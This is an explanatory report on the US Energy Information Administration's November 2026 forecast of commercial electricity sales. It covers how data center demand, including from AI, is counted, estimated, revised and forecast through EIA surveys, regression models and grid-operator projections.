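# Commercial electricity sales and AI data centers in the EIA's November 2026 forecast

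## The forecast and the terms needed to read it

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency within the Department of Energy. Each month it publishes the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (STEO), a forecast of American energy supply, demand and prices. The 2026 editions run to the end of 2027. In the edition of 10 November 2026, EIA forecast that commercial customers would buy 1,557 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2026, up from a record 1,503 billion in 2025. Commercial sales include electricity for offices, supermarkets and other shops, schools, hospitals and street lights. They also include electricity for most data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). The forecast has no separate line for data centers, so any estimate of AI's electricity use based on it has to start from the commercial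 total.

By law, EIA needs no approval from outside the agency for its data or forecasts, as it notes at the front of the September edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Its forecast for a given year changes from one edition to the next because each uses newer data. EIA finished modeling for the November edition on 5 November, so the 2026 figure combines recorded and forecast sales. By late August, EIA had published monthly sales through June. The next edition is due on 8 December.

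### Sectors, sales and consumption

EIA divides electricity customers into four sectors. The residential sector consists of homes. The commercial sector includes offices, shops, public buildings, street lighting and most data centers. The industrial sector is mainly factories, mines, farms and construction sites. The transportation sector, mostly electric railways, bought only about 7 billion kWh in 2025, and news reports usually leave it out. The companies that sell the electricity assign each customer to a sector, and they do not all use the same rule.

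In this report, "retail sales" means what EIA calls "sales to ultimate customers". In the notes to its regional sales table, EIA defines these as electricity that utilities and power marketers sell to customers who will use it and not resell it. (A power marketer sells electricity without necessarily owning the wires that deliver it.) The definition also covers electricity from solar panels on a customer's premises when an outside company owns the panels and sells their output to that customer.

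Some electricity never passes through a retail sale. A paper mill with its own generator, for example, may burn its waste wood and use the power on the spot. EIA calls this direct use, and counts in it the electricity that commercial and industrial sites generate and use themselves. Direct use also includes power that a generator sells or transfers to a facility next door or on the same site, where EIA has no information on the revenue. That clause could apply to a data center beside a power plant. The sum is then simple:

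total consumption = retail sales + direct use

In EIA's November forecast, total U.S. electricity consumption in 2026 is 4,306 billion kWh. Retail sales to homes, commercial customers and industry account for 4,164 billion kWh of that, and sales to transportation add about 7 billion. The remainder, roughly 135 billion kWh, is direct use. Retail sales therefore make up about 97% of consumption.

The electricity page of the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts total US generation in 2026 at 4,539 billion kWh, about 230 billion kWh more than consumption. Most of the gap is electricity lost in transmission and distribution, but imports, mismatched reporting periods and estimation error also affect it.

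These totals are easy to confuse, and EIA does not always distinguish between them. Its September overview called 4,211 billion kWh the forecast for 2027 "electricity sales", but the later section on electricity called the same number "total electricity consumption". It is a sales figure. Comparing it with the November forecast for 2027 consumption, 4,370 billion kWh, would suggest that the forecast rose by 159 billion kWh in two months, when nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in definition.

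### The November 2026 figures

| Billion kWh | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential sales | 1,515 (preliminary) | 1,546 | lower |
| Commercial sales | 1,503 | 1,557 | higher |
| Industrial sales | 1,042 (preliminary) | 1,061 | higher |
| Total consumption | 4,216 | 4,306 | 4,370 |

A Taiwanese news report on the November edition, 吳 (2026), *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高*, gives the 2026 sector forecasts. It prints the national totals ten times too small, with 421.6 billion kWh for 2025 instead of 4,216 billion. The error is clear because the report's sector forecasts for 2026 add up to almost ten times its printed total for that year. The corrected totals are also close to those in the October edition, which Folha de S.Paulo's *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026) gave as 4,195, 4,288 and 4,356 billion kWh.

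The 2025 column combines data published at two different times. The residential and industrial figures come from the August release of EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), in which all the 2025 numbers are preliminary estimates from a sample of sellers. EIA raised its total for 2025 by 21 billion kWh between the October and November editions, so the August figures are too low a base for the November forecasts. As a result, subtracting the 2025 column from the 2026 column gives a combined gain of 104 billion kWh for the three sectors but a gain of only 90 billion kWh for total consumption.

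EIA's November forecast puts commercial sales 54 billion kWh, or 3.6%, above its newer 2025 figure of 1,503 billion kWh. Measured from the August figure for 2025, 1,493 billion kWh, the increase would be 64 billion kWh, or 4.3%. The smaller increase is the better measure because it compares two figures based on the same information. That 54 billion kWh equals 60% of the expected increase in total consumption.

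A kilowatt-hour measures energy, whereas the size of a data center is usually given as power, in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). To convert an annual total into average power, one divides by the 8,760 hours in a year:

54 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 6.2 million kilowatts = 6.2 GW

The extra commercial demand in 2026 is therefore equivalent to a constant load of 6.2 GW throughout the year, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The same calculation gives an average of about 178 GW for all commercial sales in 2026.

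The 6.2 GW is an average, not a measure of how much equipment customers connected during the year. Suppose a data center with a steady load of 1 GW starts up on 1 July 2026. It adds about 4.4 billion kWh to sales in 2026, which converts to an average of half a gigawatt over the year. In 2027 it runs for the full year and adds a further 4.3 billion kWh to the annual total, even without any new equipment. Growth in annual sales therefore lags behind construction. Sites that run below their rated capacity also add less to sales than that capacity would suggest.

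The forecast also puts commercial sales above residential sales for a full year. Mining Weekly's *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026), which covers the July edition, reports that EIA expected this to be the first time on record. The margin in the November forecast is only 11 billion kWh, or 0.7%, and a very cold December could narrow it. Commercial sales already exceeded residential sales in the twelve months to June 2026, by 1,517 billion kWh to 1,511 billion in EIA's preliminary count. A year earlier, residential sales were ahead by 36 billion kWh.

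In its November commentary, EIA expects commercial and industrial demand to rise in 2027 and residential demand to fall because it assumes a milder summer. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reported 2027 growth rates from EIA's October edition of 2.8% for the commercial sector and 2.7% for industry. Applied to the November levels for 2026, those rates give about 1,600 billion kWh of commercial sales and 1,090 billion kWh of industrial sales, a combined gain of some 72 billion kWh. Total consumption rises by only 64 billion kWh in the November forecast. If direct use and transportation hold steady, residential sales would have to fall by about 8 billion kWh, consistent with the decline EIA expects. These are estimates, and EIA's own November figures for 2027 may differ by several billion kWh. By these estimates, commercial growth slows a little in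 2027, to the equivalent of about 5 GW of additional average demand.

### Commercial sales since 2016

Growth of 3.6% stands out against recent years, though it would have been unremarkable for much of the twentieth century. EIA records the years just before this growth as follows:

| Year | Commercial sales (billion kWh) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,367 | |
| 2017 | 1,353 | −1.0% |
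| 2018 | 1,382 | +2.1% |
| 2019 | 1,361 | −1.5% |
| 2020 | 1,287 | −5.4% |
| 2021 | 1,328 | +3.2% |
| 2022 | 1,391 | +4.7% |
| 2023 | 1,408 | +1.2% |
| 2024 | 1,451 | +3.0% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 1,493 | +2.9% |

Commercial sales fluctuated with no clear trend between 2016 and 2019 and ended slightly lower than they began. In 2020 the pandemic emptied offices and shops, and sales fell by 73 billion kWh. The fastest growth in the table, in 2022, was largely recovery, since sales did not pass their 2018 level until that year. They have set a record every year since. From 2023 to the 2026 forecast, sales rise by 149 billion kWh, or about 17 GW of average demand, compared with 41 billion kWh from 2016 to 2023.

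Based on the newer figure of 1,503 billion kWh for 2025, sales also grew 3.6% that year, so the November forecast has growth continuing at the same pace in 2026. The difference between the 2.9% in the table and the 3.6% in the forecast is due only to the change of base, not to faster growth.

### How EIA explains the growth

On the electricity page of the November edition, EIA attributes the rise in generation in 2026 to "growing demand from the commercial sector and hot temperatures this past summer". The page does not mention data centers. This explanation is thin because "the commercial sector" is a class of customer, and the phrase doesn't explain why those customers are buying more.

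EIA was more specific earlier in the year. EIA (2026) put "fueled by data centers" in the headline of its press release for the January edition, and its administrator, Tristan Abbey, said that "large computing facilities, including data centers" were largely behind rising demand through 2027. The American Public Power Association reported at the time that EIA also attributed the growth in commercial sales to such facilities. In August, EIA called data centers the main driver of demand growth, according to Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026).

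In September, EIA attributed the growth to "data center development and increased manufacturing activity". Commercial customers accounted for 63% of the expected increase in retail sales in 2026 and 56% in 2027, and industrial customers for 22% and 36%. These percentages cover whole sectors, so the 63% also includes growth from sources such as new warehouses and additional office air conditioning, and can't be used as the data center share.

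EIA still named data centers in September and has since raised its forecast for commercial sales, so the November wording should not be read as a change of mind. The hot summer also matters, because heat raises commercial sales as well as residential ones. In September, EIA assumed 5% more cooling degree days than the ten-year summer average. Cooling degree days measure how far, and for how long, temperatures exceed the level at which buildings need cooling.

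Still, weather does not explain the growth before the summer. In EIA's preliminary data, commercial sales in the first half of 2026 were 3.3% higher than a year earlier, while residential sales fell by 0.6%. The largest commercial gain, 5.2%, came in April, when most buildings need little heating or cooling. April also had the lowest residential sales of any month in 2025. This suggests that the growth came from customers who use electricity regardless of temperature. Data centers fit that description well, although they cannot be identified in the monthly figures.

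The link between data centers and AI comes mostly from the press. In the January and September passages, EIA wrote of "data centers" and "large computing facilities". A year before the November forecast, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) attributed growth in the region that includes Texas to data centers and cryptocurrency mining. In news coverage of the same series of forecasts, Facilities Dive described the commercial sector in May as including bitcoin miners, cloud computing and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers. Mining Weekly cited AI and cryptocurrency in July. Folha de S.Paulo, carrying a Reuters story on the October edition, cited AI data centers and electrification (the switch from fuels to electricity in heating and transport). 吳 attributed the November forecast to AI data centers and electrification, but neither appears in EIA's explanation on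 its electricity page that month.

The press accounts are plausible because AI is a major use of new data centers, but EIA's sector totals do not separate AI from other computing. A bitcoin mine or a server hall that stores company email can also raise commercial sales.

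## How a data center's electricity is counted as a commercial sale

A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) uses 72 million kWh in June and 876 million kWh over a full year, which is slightly less than 0.06% of the commercial sales that EIA forecasts for 2026. EIA learns of this electricity only from the company that sells it, which reports a single total for the data center and its other customers.

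### From the meter to the published total

A meter at the site records how much electricity the data center receives. The utility bills the data center under a rate schedule, a published set of prices and conditions for customers of a particular kind or size. The utility also assigns the account to a customer class, which determines where the electricity appears in national statistics.

EIA collects sales data through an annual survey, Form EIA-861, and a monthly one, Form EIA-861M. In a Federal Register notice (2025), EIA estimated that about 1,735 companies would complete the annual form and 650 the monthly one. Another 1,692 small sellers file a shorter annual form, Form EIA-861S.

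The two main forms have one column for each of the four sectors. On the monthly form, EIA instructs respondents to enter electricity sold "for commercial purposes" in the commercial column and "for industrial purposes" in the industrial one. Those descriptions are nearly circular, so EIA adds a guide in which it describes commercial customers as "non-manufacturing business establishments" and lists examples for each sector. EIA repeats the guide almost word for word in its instructions for the annual form. The guide doesn't mention data centers, but a data center manufactures nothing, so on a plain reading it belongs in the commercial column.

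The seller therefore adds the data center's 72,000 megawatt-hours for June to its sales to other commercial customers in the same state. By the last day of July, the seller must send EIA a return with its total commercial sales, revenue and number of customers in each state. Nobody can pick out the data center from these totals.

In states with retail competition, a data center may buy its electricity from a power marketer while the local utility only delivers it. Both companies report the same kilowatt-hours, the marketer as energy sold without delivery and the utility as delivery without energy. EIA leaves the delivery-only figures out of total sales to avoid counting the electricity twice, as the source note to EIA's *2023 Total Electric Industry- Sales* shows. The data center's electricity is therefore counted as a commercial sale if the marketer reports it in the commercial sector.

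The monthly survey covers only some sellers. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) describes a "cutoff sample", meaning that EIA takes the largest companies instead of choosing at random. The industry has some 3,427 companies, and the sample includes nearly all investor-owned utilities, all retail power marketers and a selection of municipal and cooperative utilities. For December 2024, 620 of the 644 sampled companies replied. The sample generally covers more than 80% of sales in each category that EIA publishes.

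A data center that buys from a large investor-owned utility or a marketer thus enters the monthly figures directly. One that buys from a rural cooperative may not. For sellers outside the sample, EIA uses a regression model, which works out how the sampled companies' sales this month relate to their sales in the last completed annual survey. It fits the model separately for each sector and region. In simplified form:

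estimated sales this month = ratio for the sector and region × the seller's sales in the last annual survey

Suppose a cooperative outside the sample sold 300 million kWh to commercial customers in the last annual survey, and the sampled companies' June sales equal 9% of their annual sales. EIA would estimate the cooperative's June sales at 27 million kWh. If the 100 MW data center had opened on the cooperative's lines since that survey, the true figure would be about 99 million. The estimate would omit the difference until the cooperative filed its next annual return or joined the monthly sample. This kind of error makes early figures too low when large new customers are opening. It is hard to tell how much electricity EIA misses this way because it has adjusted the size threshold for the sample over time.

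Companies that sell less than 200 million kWh a year report their total sales on the short form, without dividing them by sector, and complete the full form only once every eight years. They account for about 2% of national sales. They are unlikely to supply many large data centers, because even one mid-sized data center would push its seller over the limit. A constant load of 23 MW uses just over 200 million kWh in a year.

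EIA adds up the reported and estimated sales and publishes the total about eight weeks after the month ends. For June 2026, it put commercial sales at 135 billion kWh. The example data center would account for 0.05% of that.

The months in the published table do not quite match calendar months. Under the form's instructions, sellers report electricity used between the first and last day of the month, whatever the customer's billing cycle. But EIA's note to the table says sales are added up from bills that cover 28 to 35 days, some of them outside the month. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, although sellers may estimate when they lack exact data. For a steady load of 100 MW, a 28-day bill covers 67 million kWh and a 35-day bill covers 84 million, 25% more. Most of this difference cancels out over twelve months, so it matters little for an annual forecast, but it is a reason for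 caution about growth in a single month, such as the 5.2% rise in commercial sales in April 2026.

### Industry code or size of demand

According to the same note, EIA lets sellers separate commercial from industrial customers in either of two ways. They can use codes from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), the government's standard list of business activities, or they can go by whether a customer's demand or usage falls within limits set by a rate schedule. Demand is the rate at which a customer draws power, in kilowatts or megawatts.

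Data centers fall fairly clearly in the commercial sector under the industry codes. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2024) explains how EIA uses these codes to assign power plants to sectors. Farming, mining, construction, manufacturing, gas distribution and water supply are industrial, power companies have their own sector, and everything else is commercial. EIA wrote this scheme for power plants, not retail customers. A seller that followed it would still report data centers as commercial, because data processing and hosting companies have codes beginning with 518, which are outside the industrial and power company groups. Most cryptocurrency mines should also count as commercial, since "mining" in the industrial list refers to activities such as digging coal and extracting oil.

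A utility that classifies customers by size may count a data center as industrial. For example, two identical 100 MW data centers could be in neighboring service areas. One utility might classify customers by industry code and report its data center as commercial. The other might have a "large power" rate for every customer above 5 MW and report all of them as industrial. Each data center would add 876 million kWh a year to total retail sales, but only the first would add to commercial sales.

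A size rule also puts some small factories, such as a machine shop on a small-business rate, in the commercial column. Among data centers, the rule mainly moves the largest sites from the commercial column to the industrial one. New AI data centers are among the largest, so they are the most likely to be counted as industrial.

Commercial sales can also change when a utility changes how it classifies customers. If the second utility switched to industry codes in January 2026, commercial sales for the year would rise by 876 million kWh and industrial sales would fall by the same amount, with no change in electricity use. EIA expects commercial sales to grow by 54 billion kWh in 2026, and it would take about 62 switches of this size to account for all of that growth. Reclassification is therefore unlikely to explain the whole national increase, but a few switches could easily distort the figures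 for a single state.

EIA warns in its note to the sales table that changes from year to year may reflect new definitions or reclassified customers, particularly in the commercial and industrial sectors. The technical notes to the April 2024 *Electric Power Monthly* give "a substantial reclassification of sales" as an example of when EIA's estimating model may not apply. The model assumes a stable relationship between a company's current sales and its last annual figure, and moving a large customer to another sector breaks that relationship. EIA may then add the company's reported figure to the total without using it to estimate other companies' sales.

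EIA has also changed the sectors. Sellers used to report some customers as "Other". EIA replaced that class with the transportation sector and told sellers to move the remaining customers, including street lighting, to commercial. The *Monthly Energy Review* gives estimates of commercial sales for 1949 to 2002 and survey results from 2003 on, so comparisons between the two periods need some care.

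The evidence that sellers report data centers as industrial is indirect, because the published tables give sector totals without naming customers. The best evidence is in the June 2024 STEO, in which EIA slightly raised its forecasts for both commercial and industrial sales because it had changed its expectations of power demand from data centers. EIA would have had little reason to change the industrial forecast if every data center were counted as commercial. But the passage doesn't name a utility or site or give an amount, so it can't be used to estimate how much data center electricity is in the industrial figures.

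### Why neither form has a line for data centers

Sellers organize their records by meter and rate, and the forms follow that arrangement. To add a column for data centers, EIA would have to define the term, and sellers would have to check which customers met the definition. Some cases would be difficult because the seller sees only one customer and one total. A bank's server hall may share a meter with the offices above it, and a car plant may run its own computing center behind the factory's meter.

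Electric cars pose a similar problem. Utilities do not treat car charging as a separate class of service, so the electricity counts as residential, commercial or industrial depending on where the driver plugs in. EIA publishes experimental estimates of this use based on vehicle registrations and sales, miles driven and fuel economy. The April 2024 *Electric Power Monthly* had three tables of these estimates and none for data centers. A similar calculation for data centers would be harder because no registry records which servers are in use and how heavily.

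A data center column could also reveal the electricity use of individual companies. EIA already warns that some of its sales statistics come from fewer than three sellers, or mostly from one or two, so a knowledgeable person could closely estimate what a seller reported. In a state with only one or two large data centers, a separate column would come close to disclosing how much electricity each one uses. EIA does not give this as a reason for leaving the column out, but it would have to address the problem if it added one.

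EIA could have changed the forms in August 2025, when it sought public comment on renewing its electricity surveys for another three years. In the Federal Register notice, it proposed ending a survey of solar panel shipments and updating the number of power plants that report, but it did not propose a new category of electricity customer. Its supporting statement of March 2026 still lists the same four sectors. EIA has instead chosen to approach data centers directly. In a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, it said that voluntary pilot surveys would help it write the questions for a mandatory one.

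### How the 2023 figures changed

Monthly figures are preliminary until the results of the annual survey replace them. Sellers must file their annual returns by 30 April of the following year, and may correct their monthly figures then. EIA needs several more months to check the returns and estimate what is missing. It published the final data for 2023 in October 2024. Before the annual results are ready, EIA revises the monthly figures only if it finds a significant error. It also uses the new annual data as the base for estimating more recent months, so those figures change too.

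EIA published *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* on 28 June 2024, before the final data were ready. The article put 2023 commercial sales 14 billion kWh, or 1%, above their 2019 level, which agrees with the preliminary figure in the April 2024 STEO. In the final data, the increase is 47 billion kWh, or 3.5%. The 2019 figure did not change, so the whole difference comes from the revision to 2023.

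| Billion kWh | 2019 | 2023, preliminary | 2023, final | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1,360.9 | 1,374.9 | 1,408.1 | +33.2 |
| Industrial | 1,002.4 | 1,024.9 | 1,009.3 | −15.6 |
| Residential | 1,440.3 | 1,454.7 | 1,450.0 | −4.7 |
| All sectors, including transportation | 3,811.2 | 3,861.3 | 3,874.3 | +13.0 |

In the preliminary data, industrial sales had grown much more than commercial sales since 2019, but in the final data commercial sales had grown more. The revision cut the industrial increase from 22.5 billion kWh to 6.9 billion. It also changed a fall in commercial sales of about 16 billion kWh between 2022 and 2023 into a rise of 17 billion.

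Some of the 33 billion kWh may have come from customers that moved between sectors. Such moves leave total sales unchanged, but the total rose by 13 billion kWh, while the industrial and residential figures fell by about 20 billion combined. Moves between sectors can therefore explain at most about 20 billion of the 33 billion kWh, or some 60%, unless other corrections raised industrial or residential sales and masked larger moves. There is no firm lower limit, because the preliminary industrial figure may have been too high for unrelated reasons.

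A comparison of the preliminary and final figures by region gives a better idea of where reclassification is likely:

| Revision to 2023 sales, billion kWh | Commercial | Industrial | Residential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West South Central (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Louisiana) | +11.2 | −8.5 | +2.1 | +5.0 |
| Pacific coast (California, Oregon, Washington) | +7.6 | −1.4 | 0.0 | +6.1 |
| South Atlantic (Delaware to Florida, including Virginia) | +7.4 | −2.5 | −2.4 | +2.3 |
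| West North Central (the Dakotas to Missouri) | +3.3 | −3.4 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Mountain (Montana to Arizona) | +2.1 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| All other states | +1.7 | +2.3 | −3.3 | +0.8 |

In the West North Central and Mountain regions, the commercial increase is nearly equal to the industrial decrease, which is what reclassification would produce. The West South Central region has the largest revisions in both sectors, and three-quarters of its commercial increase is matched by an industrial decrease. If reclassification caused all the matching changes in these three regions, it would explain about 14 billion kWh, or 42% of the national revision to commercial sales. On the Pacific coast, by contrast, most of the commercial increase was electricity missing from the preliminary total.

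These regional matches are suggestive, but they can't prove that any particular customer moved between sectors, because two unrelated errors of similar size would look the same. Data from North Dakota suggest that computing was involved. In June 2024, EIA reported that the state's commercial sales had grown by 2.6 billion kWh, or 37%, since 2019, and attributed the growth to large computing facilities. Those numbers imply sales of about 9.6 billion kWh in 2023, but the final figure is 10.9 billion. The preliminary data had apparently omitted more than a billion kWh of commercial sales, or counted them in another sector, in a state where data centers and similar sites were driving growth.

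Even without the full 20 billion kWh, commercial sales in 2023 would be 2.0% above their 2019 level, twice the growth that EIA reported in June 2024. Removing those sales is right if the customers were already operating in 2019 and sellers counted them as industrial then, because moving them to the commercial category exaggerates commercial growth. If the customers opened later and sellers first put them in the wrong category, the final figure of 3.5% is the better measure.

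The 2023 revision raised commercial sales by 2.4%, and sampling error is unlikely to account for much of that. EIA designs the monthly sample to keep the relative standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from estimating sales by sellers outside the sample, below 1% for each sector in each state. Random errors in different states partly cancel, so the national error should be smaller. The relative standard error does not cover mistakes in the returns or differences in how sellers interpret the categories. It may also miss the effect of large new customers at companies outside the sample, since the model has no record of them.

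The figures for 2024 point more clearly to missing sales. EIA's April 2025 STEO put commercial sales in 2024 at 1,434.0 billion kWh, and the final figure is 1,450.9 billion, or 1.2% higher. The industrial figure also rose, by 3.3 billion kWh, so a net move from industrial to commercial is unlikely to explain the increase. The residential figure fell by 6.7 billion, which leaves at least 10 billion kWh of the commercial increase without a matching decrease elsewhere.

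Both revisions raised commercial sales. The preliminary commercial figures for early 2026 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although two years are not enough to establish a rule. If EIA keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish the final figure for 2026 in the autumn of 2027.

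## How EIA forecasts commercial sales

EIA starts with regional equations that relate commercial electricity use to weather, jobs, income and prices. These equations do little to predict demand from new data centers, so EIA also uses demand projections from two grid operators, PJM and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from Illinois to New Jersey and south to North Carolina. ERCOT runs it in most of Texas.

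### The regional equations

EIA documented this part of the model in *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (January 2023) and may have changed some details since.

EIA first assembles a monthly history of sales from its annual and monthly surveys. In most cases it converts each month's sales to a daily average, so that February's sales do not look low just because the month is shorter. The history ends a couple of months before each edition. To estimate the missing months, probably September and October for the November 2026 edition, EIA uses weekly figures on electricity output from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. These figures track total sales closely but do not divide them by sector, so they would include the electricity used by a data center that opened in October without identifying it as commercial.

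EIA then forecasts sales separately for each of the nine census divisions, which are groups of neighboring states: New England, Middle Atlantic, South Atlantic, East North Central, West North Central, East South Central, West South Central, Mountain and Pacific. It splits the Pacific division into two regions, one for Alaska and Hawaii and one for California, Oregon and Washington, making ten regional forecasts. Texas has no forecast of its own, although an older version of the model treated Texas, California, Florida and New York separately, according to EIA's *Regional Short-Term Energy Model (RSTEM) Overview*.

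For each region, EIA fits a linear regression, which estimates from past months how much sales tend to change when other quantities change. The commercial equation has six explanatory variables. The documentation lists them without printing the equation, but in simplified form it would look like this:

daily sales = a + b₁ × electricity price + b₂ × consumer price index + b₃ × disposable income + b₄ × cooling degree days + b₅ × heating degree days + b₆ × private-sector employment + c × last month's daily sales + seasonal terms

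The letters stand for numbers that EIA estimates from the region's history, and the documentation does not give their values. Most of the model's equations include the previous month's value. Some have terms that account for months that are regularly high or low and for one-time events such as hurricanes.

The weather data come from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Cooling degree days measure how far a day's average temperature is above a base, usually 65°F, and heating degree days measure how far it is below. A day that averages 80°F adds 15 cooling degree days, and a day that averages 40°F adds 25 heating degree days. EIA weights the state figures by current population, so the weather in fast-growing states counts for more over time.

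EIA forecasts the economic variables with a commercial model of the US economy, now supplied by S&P Global. EIA enters its own energy price forecasts, and the model produces forecasts of employment, income and output that are consistent with them.

Weather has a statistically significant effect on commercial sales in every region, and employment has one in most. EIA found no significant effect of price in most regions, although in theory higher prices should reduce sales.

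EIA leaves the number of commercial customers out of the equation because reclassification can make that number fluctuate widely from year to year. Its industrial equations include extra terms for years when large customers changed class, but the documentation does not describe a similar adjustment for commercial sales. If a utility reclassified a large data center as commercial, the change could therefore count as growth in the commercial equation.

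EIA adds up the regional results to get the national forecast. Its analysts can also adjust the output of most equations by hand with what EIA calls "add factors", which are amounts added to a result to reflect something the model may not capture, such as a long power outage. A planned data center would be another obvious reason to use one, although EIA does not mention this example in its documentation.

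### Why the equations miss new data centers

The documentation names cooling, heating, ventilation and lighting as the main uses of electricity in the commercial sector, and attributes the rest to restaurant equipment and to computers and other machines in offices. This description leaves out data centers. Employment is a sensible guide to electricity demand from other commercial buildings, since a region that adds workers usually needs more offices, shops and clinics. It is a very poor guide to demand from data centers, because they use a great deal of electricity and employ few people.

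Suppose a region has 10 million private-sector jobs and sells 500 million kWh a day to commercial customers. A group of data centers opens there with a steady load of 1 GW and a staff of 300. Commercial sales rise by 24 million kWh a day, or 4.8%. The weather variables do not change, and employment rises by 0.003%. If sales moved in proportion to employment, the equation would predict an increase of only 15,000 kWh a day.

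The term for last month's sales accounts for the data centers' extra demand only briefly. If its coefficient were 0.5, the equation would add 12 million of the extra 24 million kWh to the forecast for the first month after the data centers appeared in the sales history, 6 million to the second and 3 million to the third. Within half a year the forecast would include almost none of the extra demand, although the servers would still be running.

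EIA can refit the equation once it has more data, but the regression has no variable for data centers, so it may attribute the sales growth they cause to another variable that was rising at the time, such as income. The forecast would then depend on income growth rather than on how many data centers open. Refitting also takes work in a system that contained more than 440 statistical models in 2019. EIA's *Estimating Re-fitting Frequencies for Short-term Energy Models* (2019) examines how often to do it.

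The older RSTEM overview listed the spread of electrical equipment and changes in floor space among the influences on commercial demand, and EIA estimated their combined effect as a trend. This method works well when equipment spreads gradually through thousands of buildings, but badly when a single customer adds several hundred megawatts on a date that depends on construction and a grid connection.

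The inputs that EIA published with the November 2026 edition suggest how little of the expected growth the ordinary variables can explain:

| Change on previous year | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-farm employment | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| Cooling degree days | +10.4% | −5.9% |
| Heating degree days | −7.6% | +5.6% |
| Gross domestic product | +2.4% | +2.8% |
| Commercial electricity sales | +3.6% | about +2.8% (October edition) |

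The hot summer accounts for some of the growth in 2026. But EIA expects commercial sales to grow at nearly the same rate in 2027, even though it forecasts less need for cooling and only a small rise in employment. Disposable income, which is in the equation but not in EIA's summary table, could account for part of the increase, but probably not most of it. Incomes also rose between 2016 and 2019, when commercial sales had no clear trend.

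### Projections from PJM and ERCOT

EIA was already using more than its equations in June 2024, when it raised its commercial forecast after reviewing information from utilities and grid operators. It made the largest changes in the South Atlantic and West South Central divisions, which together accounted for 40% of US commercial demand. At that point, it expected national commercial sales to grow by only 1% in 2025.

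A year later, EIA's *We expect rapid electricity demand growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic* (2025), published on 31 July, described a more direct method, in which the agency incorporates ERCOT's and PJM's monthly projections of power demand into its sales forecasts for the relevant regions. For 2025 and 2026 respectively, EIA expected demand in ERCOT to grow by 7% and 14%, and electricity sales in PJM to grow by 3% and 4%.

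Such information can change the forecast a great deal. *Data Center Surge Drives Short-Term Energy Demand* (Cuthrell, 2025) reports that EIA, in its June 2025 edition, raised expected commercial growth from 2% a year to 3% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, mainly because of data centers in the ERCOT and PJM areas. Starting from the 1,434 billion kWh that EIA then estimated for 2024, the higher rates add about 59 billion kWh to commercial sales in 2026, which is more than the 54 billion kWh by which EIA now expects sales to grow that year.

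The projections cannot be used directly in the sales model. ERCOT covers only part of the West South Central division, so its 14% growth in 2026 became 9% for the whole division. PJM spans parts of three divisions. Grid operators also forecast the electricity that enters their networks, some of which is lost before it reaches customers. And because their totals cover every kind of customer, EIA has to decide how much of the growth to count as commercial and how much as industrial. The July 2025 article does not explain how EIA does this, so a reader cannot trace a data center project from PJM's forecast to EIA's commercial figure.

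### What the projections contain

PJM publishes its method in some detail. Its basic model resembles EIA's and uses EIA data. *2026 PJM Long Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) lists monthly sales from Forms EIA-861 and EIA-861M for 2015 to 2024 among the inputs, along with economic forecasts from Moody's Analytics. PJM runs the model through 403 scenarios based on weather from 1994 to 2024. It adds separate forecasts for electric vehicles, rooftop solar and batteries, and then adjusts for large loads. In the 2026 forecast, it adjusted for data centers in 14 of its zones, most of which correspond to a utility's territory.

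EIA uses PJM's projection, which draws on EIA's own survey data, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. The large load adjustments are the part of that projection that EIA could not get from its own surveys.

PJM avoids counting data centers twice. In a January presentation, PJM (2026) explained that in zones with existing data centers, it subtracts their load from EIA's commercial data and from its own hourly records before fitting the model. The model then describes demand without data centers, and PJM adds all the data center load it has accepted, existing and planned. EIA has no comparable record of data center load to subtract.

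The large load figures come from utilities. According to the timetable in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025), PJM requests the figures in July, receives them in early September, evaluates them during the autumn and publishes its forecast in January. The January 2026 forecast therefore reflects what utilities expected in September 2025. If EIA was still using that forecast for the November 2026 edition, the information was 14 months old.

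Less information is available about ERCOT's projections. In an earlier edition of the STEO, EIA used ERCOT's figures for "large flexible load" customers. These customers have an expected peak demand of at least 75 MW, as Modern Power Systems noted, and include cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers. EIA expected them to use 54 billion kWh in 2025, almost 60% more than in 2024 and about 10% of consumption on the ERCOT grid. That equals an average load of 6.2 GW. EIA already called their future demand uncertain in that edition.

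### Speculative and delayed projects

A grid operator's forecast would be far too high if it accepted every request for power at face value. Requesting power costs much less than building a data center, so a developer may approach utilities in several states while planning to build in only one. Each utility may then report the project to its grid operator in good faith. Developers also tend to request enough capacity for a full building, though many sites take years to fill and run below their rated maximum afterward.

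PJM tightened its checks for the 2026 forecast. In a February presentation, PJM (2026) said it separated "firm" projects, which have a service or construction commitment, from "non-firm" ones. Only firm projects can affect its capacity market, in which it pays power plants to be available. PJM assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and, without evidence for a higher figure, uses 70% of its final capacity. It also compared the utilities' requests with national projections.

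These assumptions matter most in the first year or two, the period that the STEO covers. Suppose a utility reports a 300 MW data center that will open in January. At full demand, it would use 2.6 billion kWh in its first year. Under PJM's assumptions, its demand would level off at 210 MW after three years. If demand rose steadily to that level, it would average 35 MW in the first year, and the data center would use 0.3 billion kWh, or about 12% of the full-demand figure.

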